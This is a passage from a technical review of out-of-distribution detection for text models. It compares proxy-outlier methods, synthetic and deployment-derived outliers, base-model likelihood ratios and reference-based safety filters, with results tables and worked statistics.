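Small samples can produce such figures by chance. For a detector that guesses at random, the standard deviation of the AUROC is approximately

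√[ (n + m + 1) / (12nm) ]

where n and m are the numbers of in-distribution texts and outliers. With 100 of each, this is 4.1 percentage points, so an AUROC of 46% is unremarkable. With 1,000 of each, it is 1.3 points, and 46% would be strong evidence of a reversed ranking. Repeated training runs matter too. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of logistic regression on legal text had a standard deviation of 8.4 points across five runs.

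The builder should also report the share of each source that the detector accepts at the threshold they plan to use. This share can get worse while the AUROC improves, as happened with the medical sentences. If the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution text but more than 95% of a source, the detector accepts that source more often than the text the model was built for. Retraining the language model changes its embeddings, so the builder needs to repeat the tests afterward.

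### Inspecting the missed cases

The outliers that a detector scores as most familiar show what kind of mistake it makes. Some may be acceptable inputs that the test set labels as outliers because of their source. Others may be unfamiliar texts that the model handles well, like the legal sentences. The rest, which the detector accepts but the model handles badly, are the failures a builder needs to correct.

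For each of these, the builder can look up the nearest in-distribution texts and the nearest proxies, as Wang and colleagues did for images. If the in-distribution neighbors are close and the proxies are all far, the proxy corpus probably lacks that kind of text. If some proxies are also close, the corpus covers that kind of text, and the problem may be the detector or the embeddings.

Once the system is in use, the builder can inspect real inputs in the same way. Reading a random sample of accepted texts is a slow way to find outliers when they are rare. The builder can find more by also running a second detector that uses no proxies and reading the texts that it scores as unfamiliar but the main detector accepts. If outliers in region 2 of the earlier example make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 100 accepted texts would contain about one outlier, while a sample of 100 texts chosen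 this way would contain about ten.

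## Making proxy outliers closer to the real ones

If a detector misses legal documents, the simplest remedy is to add public legal text to the proxies. This works only when the builder knows what kind of text is missing and public examples of it exist. Otherwise, the builder can reweight or alter the existing proxies, make outliers from in-distribution text, generate them with a language model, or collect them from the deployed system.

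### Giving difficult proxies more weight

Hendrycks and colleagues tried hard-example mining, which gives more weight to the proxies that the model currently handles worst. In outlier exposure, those are the proxies the classifier is most confident about. Detection improved on the hardest outliers and became slightly worse on outliers such as random noise, but the paper gives no figures. The method adds almost no computation, because training already computes a loss for each proxy. The main risk is that any in-distribution text left in the corpus also looks difficult and is given more weight.

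In the previous section's example, the news model's detector scored legal outliers as more familiar than ordinary news because legal prose was too rare among the proxies. An ideal detector ranks text by the ratio of its proxy density to its in-distribution density. The table shows this ratio before reweighting, after weighting each proxy by that detector's loss, and after counting each legal proxy three times.

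| Kind of text | Original ratio | Weighted by loss | Legal proxies counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Legal prose | 0.056 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Shopping pages | 89.5 | 3.9 | 88.6 |

Weighting proxies by loss leaves legal prose at the bottom, because proxies that resemble news are difficult too. This weighting cannot change the order for an ideal detector, because if the old ratio is t, the new one is proportional to t · log(1 + 1/t), which increases with t. Counting legal proxies three times corrects the order, but the builder has to know that legal text is the problem.

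A real network has limited capacity and training time, and hard-example mining directs more of both to the boundary. This may explain the reported gains.

### Mixing proxies with one another

Reweighting can't add anything that the corpus lacks. Yao and colleagues instead create new proxies by averaging pairs of existing ones, a method they call diverseMix:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

The mixing share λ is random, but it favors whichever proxy the model still finds more familiar. With S as the negative of the energy score, so that a higher S means a more familiar input, the best settings for their image classifiers were

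λ ~ Beta(4w₁, 4w₂), where w₁ = exp(S₁/10) / [exp(S₁/10) + exp(S₂/10)] and w₂ = 1 − w₁

The average of λ is w₁. If the two proxies have S values of 12 and 2, then w₁ is 0.73, so the first proxy makes up 73% of the mixture on average. Words can't be averaged, so for text the method mixes embeddings.

The theoretical case for mixing proxies rests on the diversity theorem, under which adding new kinds of proxies cannot raise the error bound. Yao and colleagues assume that a mixture of two classes belongs to neither, unless the mixing weight λ is close to 0 or 1. But the theorem also requires every mixture to be a true outlier. If in-distribution text lies at 0 on a line and the proxies lie at −5 and 5, an equal mixture of the proxies also lies at 0, so it is not an outlier.

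On CIFAR-100, mixing lowered the share of outliers accepted from 16.3% to 8.5%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images. Mixing with a λ that did not depend on the scores lowered the share to 12.6%. Training took 2.2 hours, compared with 2.0 hours for ordinary energy training.

On the larger test with 200 ImageNet classes, the method accepted 48.6% of far outliers, while outlier exposure accepted 55.0%. The method was no better on near outliers, accepting 59.8% compared with 59.1% for outlier exposure.

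The text experiment used SST film reviews as in-distribution text and WikiText-2 as proxy outliers. The table gives the share of outliers accepted, with the reported variation.

| Outlier source | Outlier exposure | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI sentences | 27.1% ± 2.2 | 21.6% ± 4.5 |
| Image captions | 35.7% ± 2.9 | 19.4% ± 3.8 |
| Translation test sentences | 14.3% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 3.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 5.4% ± 0.7 | 4.2% ± 3.0 |
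| Mean | 20.6% ± 1.6 | 14.3% ± 2.6 |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from image captions, and the gains on translation sentences and Yelp are within the variation. The test also left out IMDB and product reviews, which were among the hardest sources for Hendrycks and colleagues' film-review classifier. The evidence supports mixing as an easy way to broaden a narrow corpus, but not as a way to fix poor detection of near outliers.

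### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train the model on the most harmful version of the proxies within a set distance of the originals. They minimize

task loss + α · max over D′ of mean[ outlier loss on D′ ], where W(D′, proxies) ≤ R

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Searching every possible distribution is impractical, so the method moves each proxy separately to increase

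outlier loss − γ · distance moved

Here γ sets the penalty for moving the proxies. It rises when they have moved farther than R on average and falls when they have moved less. The method moves each proxy in ten small steps through embedding space, then trains the model on the result. These steps use only the layers above the embedding, which limits the extra computation.

The guarantee has this form:

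risk in use ≤ lowest achievable worst-case risk + α · L · max(W(real outliers, proxies) − R, 0) + estimation error

It assumes that the losses are bounded and that the outlier loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. If R is at least the distance between the proxies and the real outliers, the middle term disappears.

A large R, however, lets the proxies move onto the in-distribution text, where the model can't be both uncertain and correct. Suppose again that in-distribution text is at 0 and the proxies are at 5. A radius of 2 is enough to reach real outliers at 3, but reaching real outliers at −5 takes a radius of 10, which is more than enough to move every proxy to 0. Because R limits only the average movement, even a radius of 2 lets 40% of the proxies move all the way to 0. The builder also can't calculate the required R without a sample of real outliers.

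The tests used only images. Compared with outlier exposure, the method reduced the share of outliers accepted from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. In a harder case, with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share fell from 29.4% to 25.5%.

Tuning is another drawback. Wang, Fang and colleagues list candidate values for five settings, giving 7,200 combinations, and choose among them using held-out proxies. Testing on those proxies can't establish whether the radius suits the real outliers.

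### Erasing the words that matter

Near outliers resemble in-distribution text, so that text is a natural starting point for making them. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, by Kim, Jung and colleagues, describes how to do this by removing words:

1. Fine-tune a classifier, and measure the Mahalanobis distance from each training text to the nearest class.
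2. Rank the words of a text by how much attention the classifier pays to them when it forms the vector it uses for its decision.
3. Mask the words in that order, one at a time, and measure the distance again after each.
4. Stop when the distance exceeds the largest one for any training text of that class.

A film review with "dreadful" and "boring" masked still reads like part of a film review but no longer expresses a clear opinion. During training, the method sometimes replaces the masks with random words so that the model can't simply learn to recognize masks.

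The model then trains on both kinds of text with a margin loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The altered texts are treated as an extra class. The table gives the AUROC for RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score.

| In-distribution text and outliers | Ordinary training | Margin loss alone | Margin loss and altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
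| CLINC150 requests, out-of-scope requests | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| SST film reviews, Yelp reviews | 64.6% | 90.2% | 92.8% |
| Yelp reviews, SST film reviews | 91.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Five news categories, 36 others | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| IMDB reviews, edited IMDB reviews | 60.5% | 60.5% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain on film reviews came from the margin loss, which needs no outliers. The altered texts helped more at a fixed threshold, where they lowered the share of Yelp reviews accepted from 60.2% to 36.8%. With BERT instead of RoBERTa, they barely changed the AUROC on this pair (73.0% against 72.9%).

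People changed the edited IMDB reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. A sentiment classifier should handle them, so the low score in the last row matters little.

Kim and colleagues didn't test a public corpus on the same models. The closest comparison is the experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which outlier exposure with Wikipedia sentences reached an AUROC of 97.0% on film reviews and Yelp, and accepted only 5.4% of the Yelp reviews. The networks and training differed, so the comparison doesn't establish which proxies are better, but it gives no reason to replace a public corpus with altered texts when the outliers come from another source.

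Which words were masked mattered less than the method's design suggests. On film reviews, masking random words gave 92.0%, while masking the words with the most attention gave 92.8%. Detection also became worse when the method masked so many words that the altered texts moved far from the originals.

### Blending requests with different intents

Zhan and colleagues made near outliers for intent detection by blending the embeddings of two requests with different intents, and added public sentences as far outliers. When they trained the classifier on half of the 150 intents in CLINC150, accuracy was 38.8% without either kind of outlier, 48.6% with public sentences, 83.1% with blends and 88.3% with both. Most of the improvement came from the blends, and this was also true when they trained on a quarter or three quarters of the intents.

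Once the training included blends, the choice of public text hardly mattered. Accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point when the team replaced their usual mixture of Wikipedia-based questions and reviews with customer questions to a bank or with programming questions.

The method had its largest lead over the alternatives when many intents were unknown. On a separate dataset of banking questions, its accuracy was 74.1% with a quarter of the intents known, compared with 57.9% for the best competing method. With three quarters known, the accuracies were 81.1% and 78.9%.

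Blends are easy to make, but using too many can reduce accuracy. Each training batch normally contained about 100 real requests, 100 public sentences and 400 blends. Raising the number of blends to 5,000 lowered accuracy markedly, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to some blends falling within known intents. If the mixing share is uniform between 0 and 1, a tenth of all blends take more than 95% of their content from a single request. A batch with 5,000 blends would then contain about 500 mislabelled near-copies of real requests and only about 100 real requests.

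### Outliers written by a language model

Blends exist only as vectors, but a language model can write complete texts, including kinds that appear in neither the public corpus nor the in-distribution data. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B Instruct for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*.

For near outliers, the team gave the model in-distribution examples and asked for something related but different. In one prompt, they supplied comments from news sites and asked for film reviews with matching sentiment. The model generated far outliers in two steps. It first wrote, for instance, ten mathematics questions. The team then used questions of this kind as examples in a second prompt for new question-answer pairs. Finally, they removed invalid, repetitive and unusually long or short texts.

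The experiments covered nine pairs of in-distribution and outlier datasets. Eight used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters as the detector, fine-tuned to sort text into two ordinary classes and one outlier class. The in-distribution text was either news comments, which the model classified as toxic or not, or exchanges with a chatbot, which it classified as harmful or not. The second task is meant to find misaligned outputs so that a separate system can correct them. Its harmful examples all concerned nonviolent unethical behavior, such as cheating.

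The table shows the share of outliers each method accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution text. The first results column is for the best of four scores that use no outliers, and the last is for a detector trained on real outliers from the same source as the test dataset.

| In-distribution text | Outliers | Best score without outliers | Model-written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
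| News comments | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| News comments | Python problems (MBPP) | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| News comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| News comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot exchanges | School mathematics | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Chatbot exchanges | Python problems | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbot exchanges | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
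| Chatbot exchanges | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The ninth pair concerned a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Starling-RM-7B-alpha picked the better answer 98% of the time for chat but 58% for reasoning. Abbas and colleagues froze it and added one layer that recognizes reasoning tasks, so that developers can ignore the reward model's scores on them. The layer was right 94.8% of the time after training on model-written examples and 95.2% after training on real ones.

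Model-written text worked as well as real outliers for detecting far outliers, but not for near ones. Of 145 ToxiGen statements that the detector accepted, it correctly classified 111 as toxic or non-toxic, so some of the remaining errors were harmless.

Adding the class could also lower accuracy on the original task. In the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons, a classifier trained without outliers was 83.5% accurate on in-distribution text. The added class lowered this to 68.9%, and training on real outliers lowered it to 73.5%. A separate detector avoids this loss. On film reviews, it accepted 8.1% of outliers and left the original classifier's accuracy unchanged.

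These results depend on knowing what the outliers will be. The prompts specified mathematics when the test outliers were mathematics, and even the row of hash marks that precedes the final answer in GSM8K. In a further test, a detector trained on model-written ToxiGen statements and mathematics caught all the Python problems, which is some evidence that the approach works for unknown kinds of outliers. But code is very different from news comments, so this is little evidence about near outliers.

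In Hendrycks and colleagues' 2018 experiment, images from a generative network were much worse proxies than real images. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised the false alarm rate at 95% detection of outliers from 32.3% to 37.3%. The team didn't try generated text because generators of that type couldn't produce it reliably.

Generators have improved since then. The earlier kind was trained alongside an image classifier and learned little beyond the classifier's own data, whereas Llama 3 was trained on a vast range of text and could write about a subject on request. But the tests also differed. In 2018, one model was tested on every kind of outlier without any information about them, while the 2025 prompts described each kind in advance. Abbas and colleagues also compared their texts with real outliers of the right kind, not with a broad public corpus. Their results therefore don't contradict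 the earlier finding that diverse real data is better when the outliers are unknown.

### Unlabeled text from deployment

Once a system is in use, its own inputs contain the real outliers, mixed with in-distribution text. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe the mixture as

unlabeled text = (1 − π) · in-distribution text + π · real outliers

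where π is the share of outliers. Their method, Separate And Learn, has two steps. It first picks out candidate outliers by projecting each example onto the top singular vector, roughly the direction of greatest variation, and keeping those beyond a threshold. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the candidates from labeled in-distribution data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which includes this work as a chapter, summarizes the theory: the filter makes few errors under the stated conditions, and this leads to a guarantee for the classifier.

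In principle, the mixture is useful even without a filter. It contains both real outliers and in-distribution text, and the in-distribution text doesn't change how an ideal detector ranks inputs. Training on the mixture would therefore give the best possible ranking for any π above zero.

A small π requires a lot of text. Suppose that all the real outliers of the news model are legal prose, which also makes up 9% of its in-distribution text. If outliers are 1% of the traffic, legal prose rises to 9.9% of the mixture. For this excess to be twice the random variation, the builder needs about 8,300 texts in each of the clean and mixed samples. With 10% outliers, about 110 texts per sample are enough, but with 0.1%, the builder needs about 800,000. These figures assume that the builder already knows to compare the amount of legal prose, so a detector that has to learn the difference will need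 more.

Filtering raises the share of outliers among the candidates, but may not raise it enough. In the day of traffic described earlier, the threshold that passed 95% of in-distribution text would raise the share of outliers from 1% to 11%, so 89% of the candidates would still be in-distribution. In the contamination tests on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure with 90% contamination did worse than using no proxies. The wrongly flagged requests are also the most unusual in-distribution ones, so training on them as outliers could increase false alarms on those requests.

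When outliers are this rare, it is better to have people read the candidates. In the example, they would confirm only 64 outliers, but Hofmann and colleagues' summarization tests suggest that even a handful can be enough to train a detector on an easy source.

If the filter uses the score that already fails on legal text, it will never select legal text as a candidate. The builder can reduce this problem by using a different score, such as one from a detector fitted without proxies. Collecting text from users also raises privacy questions that a public corpus may not, and the system has to run with an imperfect detector while the text is being collected.

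### Which remedy fits which failure

| What the tests show | Remedy to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a known kind of text, and public examples exist | Add them, or give more weight to those already in the corpus | The builder must know which kind is missing |
| The detector misses a known kind, but no public examples exist | Have a language model write them | Weaker on near outliers |
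| The detector misses new topics or intents within the familiar source | Blend in-distribution requests, and keep the public text for far outliers | Too many blends overlap with known intents |
| The detector misses far outliers, and the corpus covers few subjects | Mix the proxies, if adding new sources is impractical | Little evidence on text |
| Real outliers seem to differ slightly from the proxies | Train against the worst nearby distribution | Tested only on images, and hard to tune |
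| The detector fails in use, for unknown reasons | Filter the traffic and have people read the candidates | Slow when outliers are rare |
| OOD scores follow formatting instead of content | Clean the corpus again | New proxies with the same flaw won't help |

Each remedy can make the detector worse on outliers it already catches, as hard-example mining did with noise. The builder therefore needs to repeat the tests on every source, not only the one where the detector failed, and to keep any outliers used to choose the remedy out of the final test.

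## Large general-purpose models and when proxies still help

The small text classifiers in the 2018 outlier exposure tests had not processed Wikipedia text before it became their proxy corpus. A large language model has usually trained on Wikipedia and much of the web, so a Wikipedia article is an outlier only because it lies outside the task. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad training data has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and OOD text.

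### Defining in-distribution text by the deployment

Hofmann and colleagues name three obstacles to OOD detection for large language models. Developers often keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a text belongs to it. The data is also so broad that it is hard to find text outside it for training or testing a detector. Finally, these models go through several training phases, and it is unclear which phase defines the distribution. A chat model may train on web pages first and on sample conversations later, so legal contracts may be common in the first phase and absent from the second.

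A builder can avoid these problems by defining the distribution based on the system's purpose. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, uses a deployment reference, which is a sample of what the system should accept. A text that differs from this reference counts as OOD, even if the model saw similar text in pretraining. For a classifier, the reference is text from its task, and for a safety filter, it is acceptable requests. Li and colleagues, in their work on SCOPE, give the example of a shopping assistant that handles orders and returns. A request for medical advice is OOD for this assistant, even if the underlying model could answer it.

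The reference also has to cover the different ways people phrase a request. Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 banking questions without changing what the customer wanted. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them. A logistic regression that used the same layer of the model, but was trained on examples of outliers, rejected 13%. The distance correctly detected the change in wording, but a bank that used it would turn away customers with ordinary questions.

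### A test against the pretraining data

Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small next-token prediction model, against its own pretraining data, a public corpus called the Pile. The Pile contains Wikipedia and web pages, so the usual proxy corpora would be in-distribution here. The team trained AP-OOD, their attention-pooling detector, on the Pile alone and compared it with input perplexity. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of Pile text.

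| Outliers | Perplexity, AUROC | AP-OOD, AUROC | Perplexity, FPR95 | AP-OOD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 65.1% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 88.3% |
| Company annual reports | 48.3% | 68.1% | 86.9% | 91.5% |
| Articles on long COVID | 89.5% | 91.8% | 68.6% | 40.3% |
| Clinical notes | 85.9% | 86.4% | 65.2% | 57.4% |
| Twitter posts | 99.2% | 99.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Mean | 77.6% | 86.7% | 59.3% | 55.8% |

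AP-OOD's gain in mean AUROC over perplexity came almost entirely from 4chan posts and annual reports, but at the usual threshold it accepted more of both than perplexity did. Its mean FPR95 was lower only because it rejected more of the medical texts, and it still accepted more than half of the outliers on average. The model had only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these figures may not carry over to larger models.

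### Pretrained embeddings and fine-tuning

When the reference is narrower, the model's broad training helps. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured distances in the embeddings of a pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it for any task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, quote those results with 20 Newsgroups as in-distribution text. The AUROC was 100% for short film reviews, 100% for sentence pairs from the reasoning dataset RTE and 99.0% for IMDB reviews. After ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, the scores fell to 98.1%, 94.5% and 96.1%.

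*Trust The Typical* attributes this to how the embeddings cluster. Pretraining puts texts from one domain in a single cluster. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into separate groups for the task's classes, and outliers can fall into the gaps between them.

But fine-tuning on in-distribution text can also improve OOD detection in language models, according to a finding listed in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. For example, fine-tuning BERT made the plain Mahalanobis distance work much better on CLINC150's user requests.

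Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) offer a way to reconcile these results in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They found that fine-tuning helped detect semantic shifts, such as new intents, but severely harmed detection of other shifts, such as a change of source. Training a classifier to separate 150 intents requires features that distinguish one intent from another, but does little to preserve those that distinguish a chat log from an email. Pretrained embeddings are therefore a good first choice for detecting text from other sources, and fine-tuned ones for detecting unfamiliar requests from the usual source.

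### The base model as the background

A builder who has fine-tuned a language model can also compare it with the base model, the version before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues use the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the whole text:

OOD score(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on contracts. For a ten-token sentence from a contract, the base model gives each token a probability of 0.2 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.4. The logarithm of the ratio is 10 · log(0.2/0.4), or about −6.9. For a three-token phrase from a recipe, the base model gives each token 0.2 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.1. The logarithm is 3 · log(0.2/0.1), or about 2.1, so the recipe correctly gets the higher score.

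Ranking by the fine-tuned model's probability alone would give the wrong order. The log-probability is −9.2 for the contract sentence and −6.9 for the recipe phrase, because each additional token lowers the total. Dividing by the base model's probability removes much of this effect.

The base model serves as the background distribution, as C4 did in the relative Mahalanobis distance. The builder doesn't have to choose or clean a proxy corpus, but the method still depends on public text because the base model was pretrained on it.

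The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on the in-distribution text.

| In-distribution text | Outliers | Fine-tuned probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB reviews | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| Voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) | Requests with two other intents | 91.2% | 99.3% |
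| CLINC150 requests | Out-of-scope requests | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Enron emails | Spam | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Text messages | Spam | 96.0% | 86.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.8% AUROC in the first row to newsgroup posts being much longer than film reviews. Reversing the detector's score would give an AUROC of 99.2%, and a detector that measured only length would probably do almost as well. The perfect results on this pair, including the one from pretrained RoBERTa, are therefore weak evidence of detector quality.

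The results on requests are more informative. On CLINC150, the ratio did slightly better than the best competing method that didn't use intent labels (90.2%), but a Mahalanobis detector that used them reached 98.2%.

This background fails on spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Such text is improbable under the base model too, so the ratio stays low. With a larger model of 13 billion parameters, the AUROC fell to 81.0%. Samples of the right outliers still helped the smaller model. When the team fine-tuned the background model on real spam, the smaller model's AUROC rose to 100.0% on text messages and 99.8% on SpamAssassin.

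Short questions are another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, on general questions from SQuAD 2.0. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21%. MetaMath tends to respond to ordinary questions with unnecessary arithmetic, so they let the model answer first and computed the ratio for the answer. This raised the AUROC to 64%, and the ratio for the answer given the question reached 74%.

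For a legal model, however, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 39% on the same outliers, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 91%. Without outliers to test on, a builder could not have known which version to use. The answer-based scores also lose the main advantage of checking the input, because the system has to generate an answer before it can reject the question.

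### Safe text as the reference

*Trust The Typical* applies the idea of a deployment reference to safety. Its detector learns only from acceptable prompts and flags anything sufficiently unlike them. The reference contains about 40,000 texts from public collections of instructions and conversations, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The detector uses this public text as in-distribution data rather than as proxy outliers.

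Three small embedding models convert each text to vectors. For each model, the detector draws a ball around every safe text, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbor. It then computes four numbers for a new text:

- **Precision** is 1 if the new text falls inside at least one of these balls, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** measures how many of the balls contain it.
- **Recall** uses a ball around the new text, which reaches to its k-th nearest neighbor among the texts under test. It is the share of safe texts inside that ball.
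- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains any safe text, and 0 otherwise.

The detector fits a statistical model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe text and scores a new text by how poorly it fits that model. One version uses a mixture of Gaussians, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the safe data.

The table gives the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when a method catches 95% of harmful ones. The last column shows the lowest rate among the other methods tested, which include commercial and open safety classifiers.

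| Harmful text | *Trust The Typical*, SVM version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets (Davidson) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Toxic news comments (Civil Comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest prompts | 87.6% | 73.8% |

*Trust The Typical* reports improvements of up to 40 times, but the comparison on tweets uses the classifier DuoGuard, with rates of 75.2% and 61.7%. Google's Perspective API did better than DuoGuard on both sets.

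A larger problem is that the safe and harmful texts in these tests come from different datasets. A harmless tweet is also unlike an instruction from Alpaca, so the methods may succeed partly by recognizing tweets. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. With OR-Bench's own safe prompts as the reference, the SVM version flagged 25.2% of the safe test prompts, compared with 14.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard. On pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, every method performed close to chance.

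The detector did better on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as students' questions. It flagged 4.4% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the attacks, which suggests that it can detect more than crude differences in style.

The low false alarm rates also depend on recall and coverage, which compare a text with the rest of the test batch. With only precision and density, the rate on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. A system that has to classify each request as it arrives would probably have a rate closer to the higher figures.

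The paper gives little indication of whether public proxies would have helped. One baseline was the relative Mahalanobis distance, but its background came from the same safe texts as the reference, so the two distances mostly canceled. The AUROC on the toxicity benchmarks was only 56% to 65%. A background fitted to C4 would have been a more useful comparison.

### Scores that rank outliers backward

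Saghir compared toxic and non-toxic texts from the same source and found that some distance scores rank them the wrong way round. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B. Nine features described how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. The OOD score was the text's distance from a set of 200–250 normal examples.

Saghir first controlled for length by sorting texts into length ranges and drawing equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each. Most of the apparent success of one comparison method, which adapts a score for detecting hallucinations, turned out to come from differences in length. With the control, its AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0% on spam and from 83.6% to 45.5% on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

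The distance score still detected spam and jailbreaks, but its AUROC on new examples of hate speech was 44.4%. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples using the same nine features reached 64.4%. The features therefore contained useful information that the distance score did not use correctly.

The cause lies in how the average squared distance of a group breaks down:

mean squared distance = squared distance of the group's center + spread around that center

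Suppose that normal texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 on one feature, while outliers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared distance from 0 is 9 for normal texts and 1 + 1 = 2 for outliers. Although the outliers' mean is farther from 0, most outliers are closer to 0 than most normal texts are. In the new hate speech examples, the difference in means added 0.38 to the outliers' mean squared distance, and the outliers' smaller spread subtracted 2.08.

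To test this explanation, Saghir gave the outliers the same overall spread as the normal texts without moving their center. The AUROC rose from 44.4% to 54.5% on hate speech but fell from 74.2% to 63.6% on spam, where the outliers had originally been more spread out. The adjustment requires labels for the outliers, so it can explain the failure but cannot correct a detector in use.

The reversal also appeared on toxic news comments (46.7%) and ironic tweets (43.5%). Five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters showed nearly the same pattern across the original four tasks. But ten further evaluations showed no clear reversal. Five results were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive.

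The news comments came from Civil Comments, which *Trust The Typical* also used. That paper's detector separated toxic comments from safe instructions with an AUROC of 96.8%, while Saghir's distance score failed to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones of similar length. The two detectors use different features, so the choice of normal text may explain only part of the gap. But a filter for a news site has to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones, as in Saghir's test.

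Public proxies might not reveal such a reversal, because Wikipedia sentences could be far from the normal comments in every feature. A few labeled toxic comments would be a better check.

### Public proxies on models above a billion parameters

A search found no 2025 or 2026 papers that test a broad public corpus, such as C4 or Wikipedia, as proxy outliers on language models with more than a billion parameters. The closest work is on SCOPE, which used frozen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and took its proxies from public datasets for a single task. Those datasets are much narrower than a web crawl.

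In one test, film reviews were the in-distribution data, the proxies were sentence pairs from RTE, and the real outliers were sentences from a translation dataset. Logistic regression trained on the proxies had an AUROC of 100%, but so did the Mahalanobis distance, which didn't use them.

In a harder test, 20 Newsgroups was the in-distribution data, TREC questions were the proxies, and MultiNLI sentence pairs were the real outliers. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than logistic regression (84% against 75%). But at a threshold set on in-distribution text, logistic regression rejected 40% of the outliers and Mahalanobis distance rejected none. The outliers were farther away than most newsgroup posts, but not farther than the most unusual ones.

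This is some evidence that proxies can still help a larger model, but the 40% result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Li and colleagues also used the proxies to choose which layer to read, so even the distance depended partly on them.

### When to add proxies

A builder using a large pretrained model can sensibly start without a proxy corpus, by collecting examples of what the system should accept and computing distances to them in pretrained embeddings. If the model is fine-tuned and the base model is available, the likelihood ratio requires only one more pass through each model. The builder should then set the threshold on held-out in-distribution text and test on several kinds of outliers, including some from the same source and of similar length.

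If these detectors already catch enough of the outliers that matter, a proxy corpus can add little. A proxy corpus is worth trying when the detectors miss a kind of text that public sources contain, or when their AUROC on such text is below 50%. Proxies that resemble the expected outliers can also help choose between scores that disagree, as the versions of the likelihood ratio did. Proxies are a poor fit for a system that should accept text on any subject, because most of a web crawl would be in-distribution.

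Builders should use any proxies to train a separate detector, since outlier exposure could damage what the model learned in pretraining. The new detector is worth adding if, at the threshold the system will use, it misses fewer outliers than the existing one on sources left out of the proxies. The improvement should also be larger than chance variation. Suppose the share of missed outliers falls from 30% to 22%. If the builder tested each detector on a separate sample of 500 outliers, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. With samples of 50, it is about 8.7 points, so the same result would be weak evidence. Repeated training runs should give a similar improvement, and detection should not get worse on any source where a missed outlier would do serious harm.
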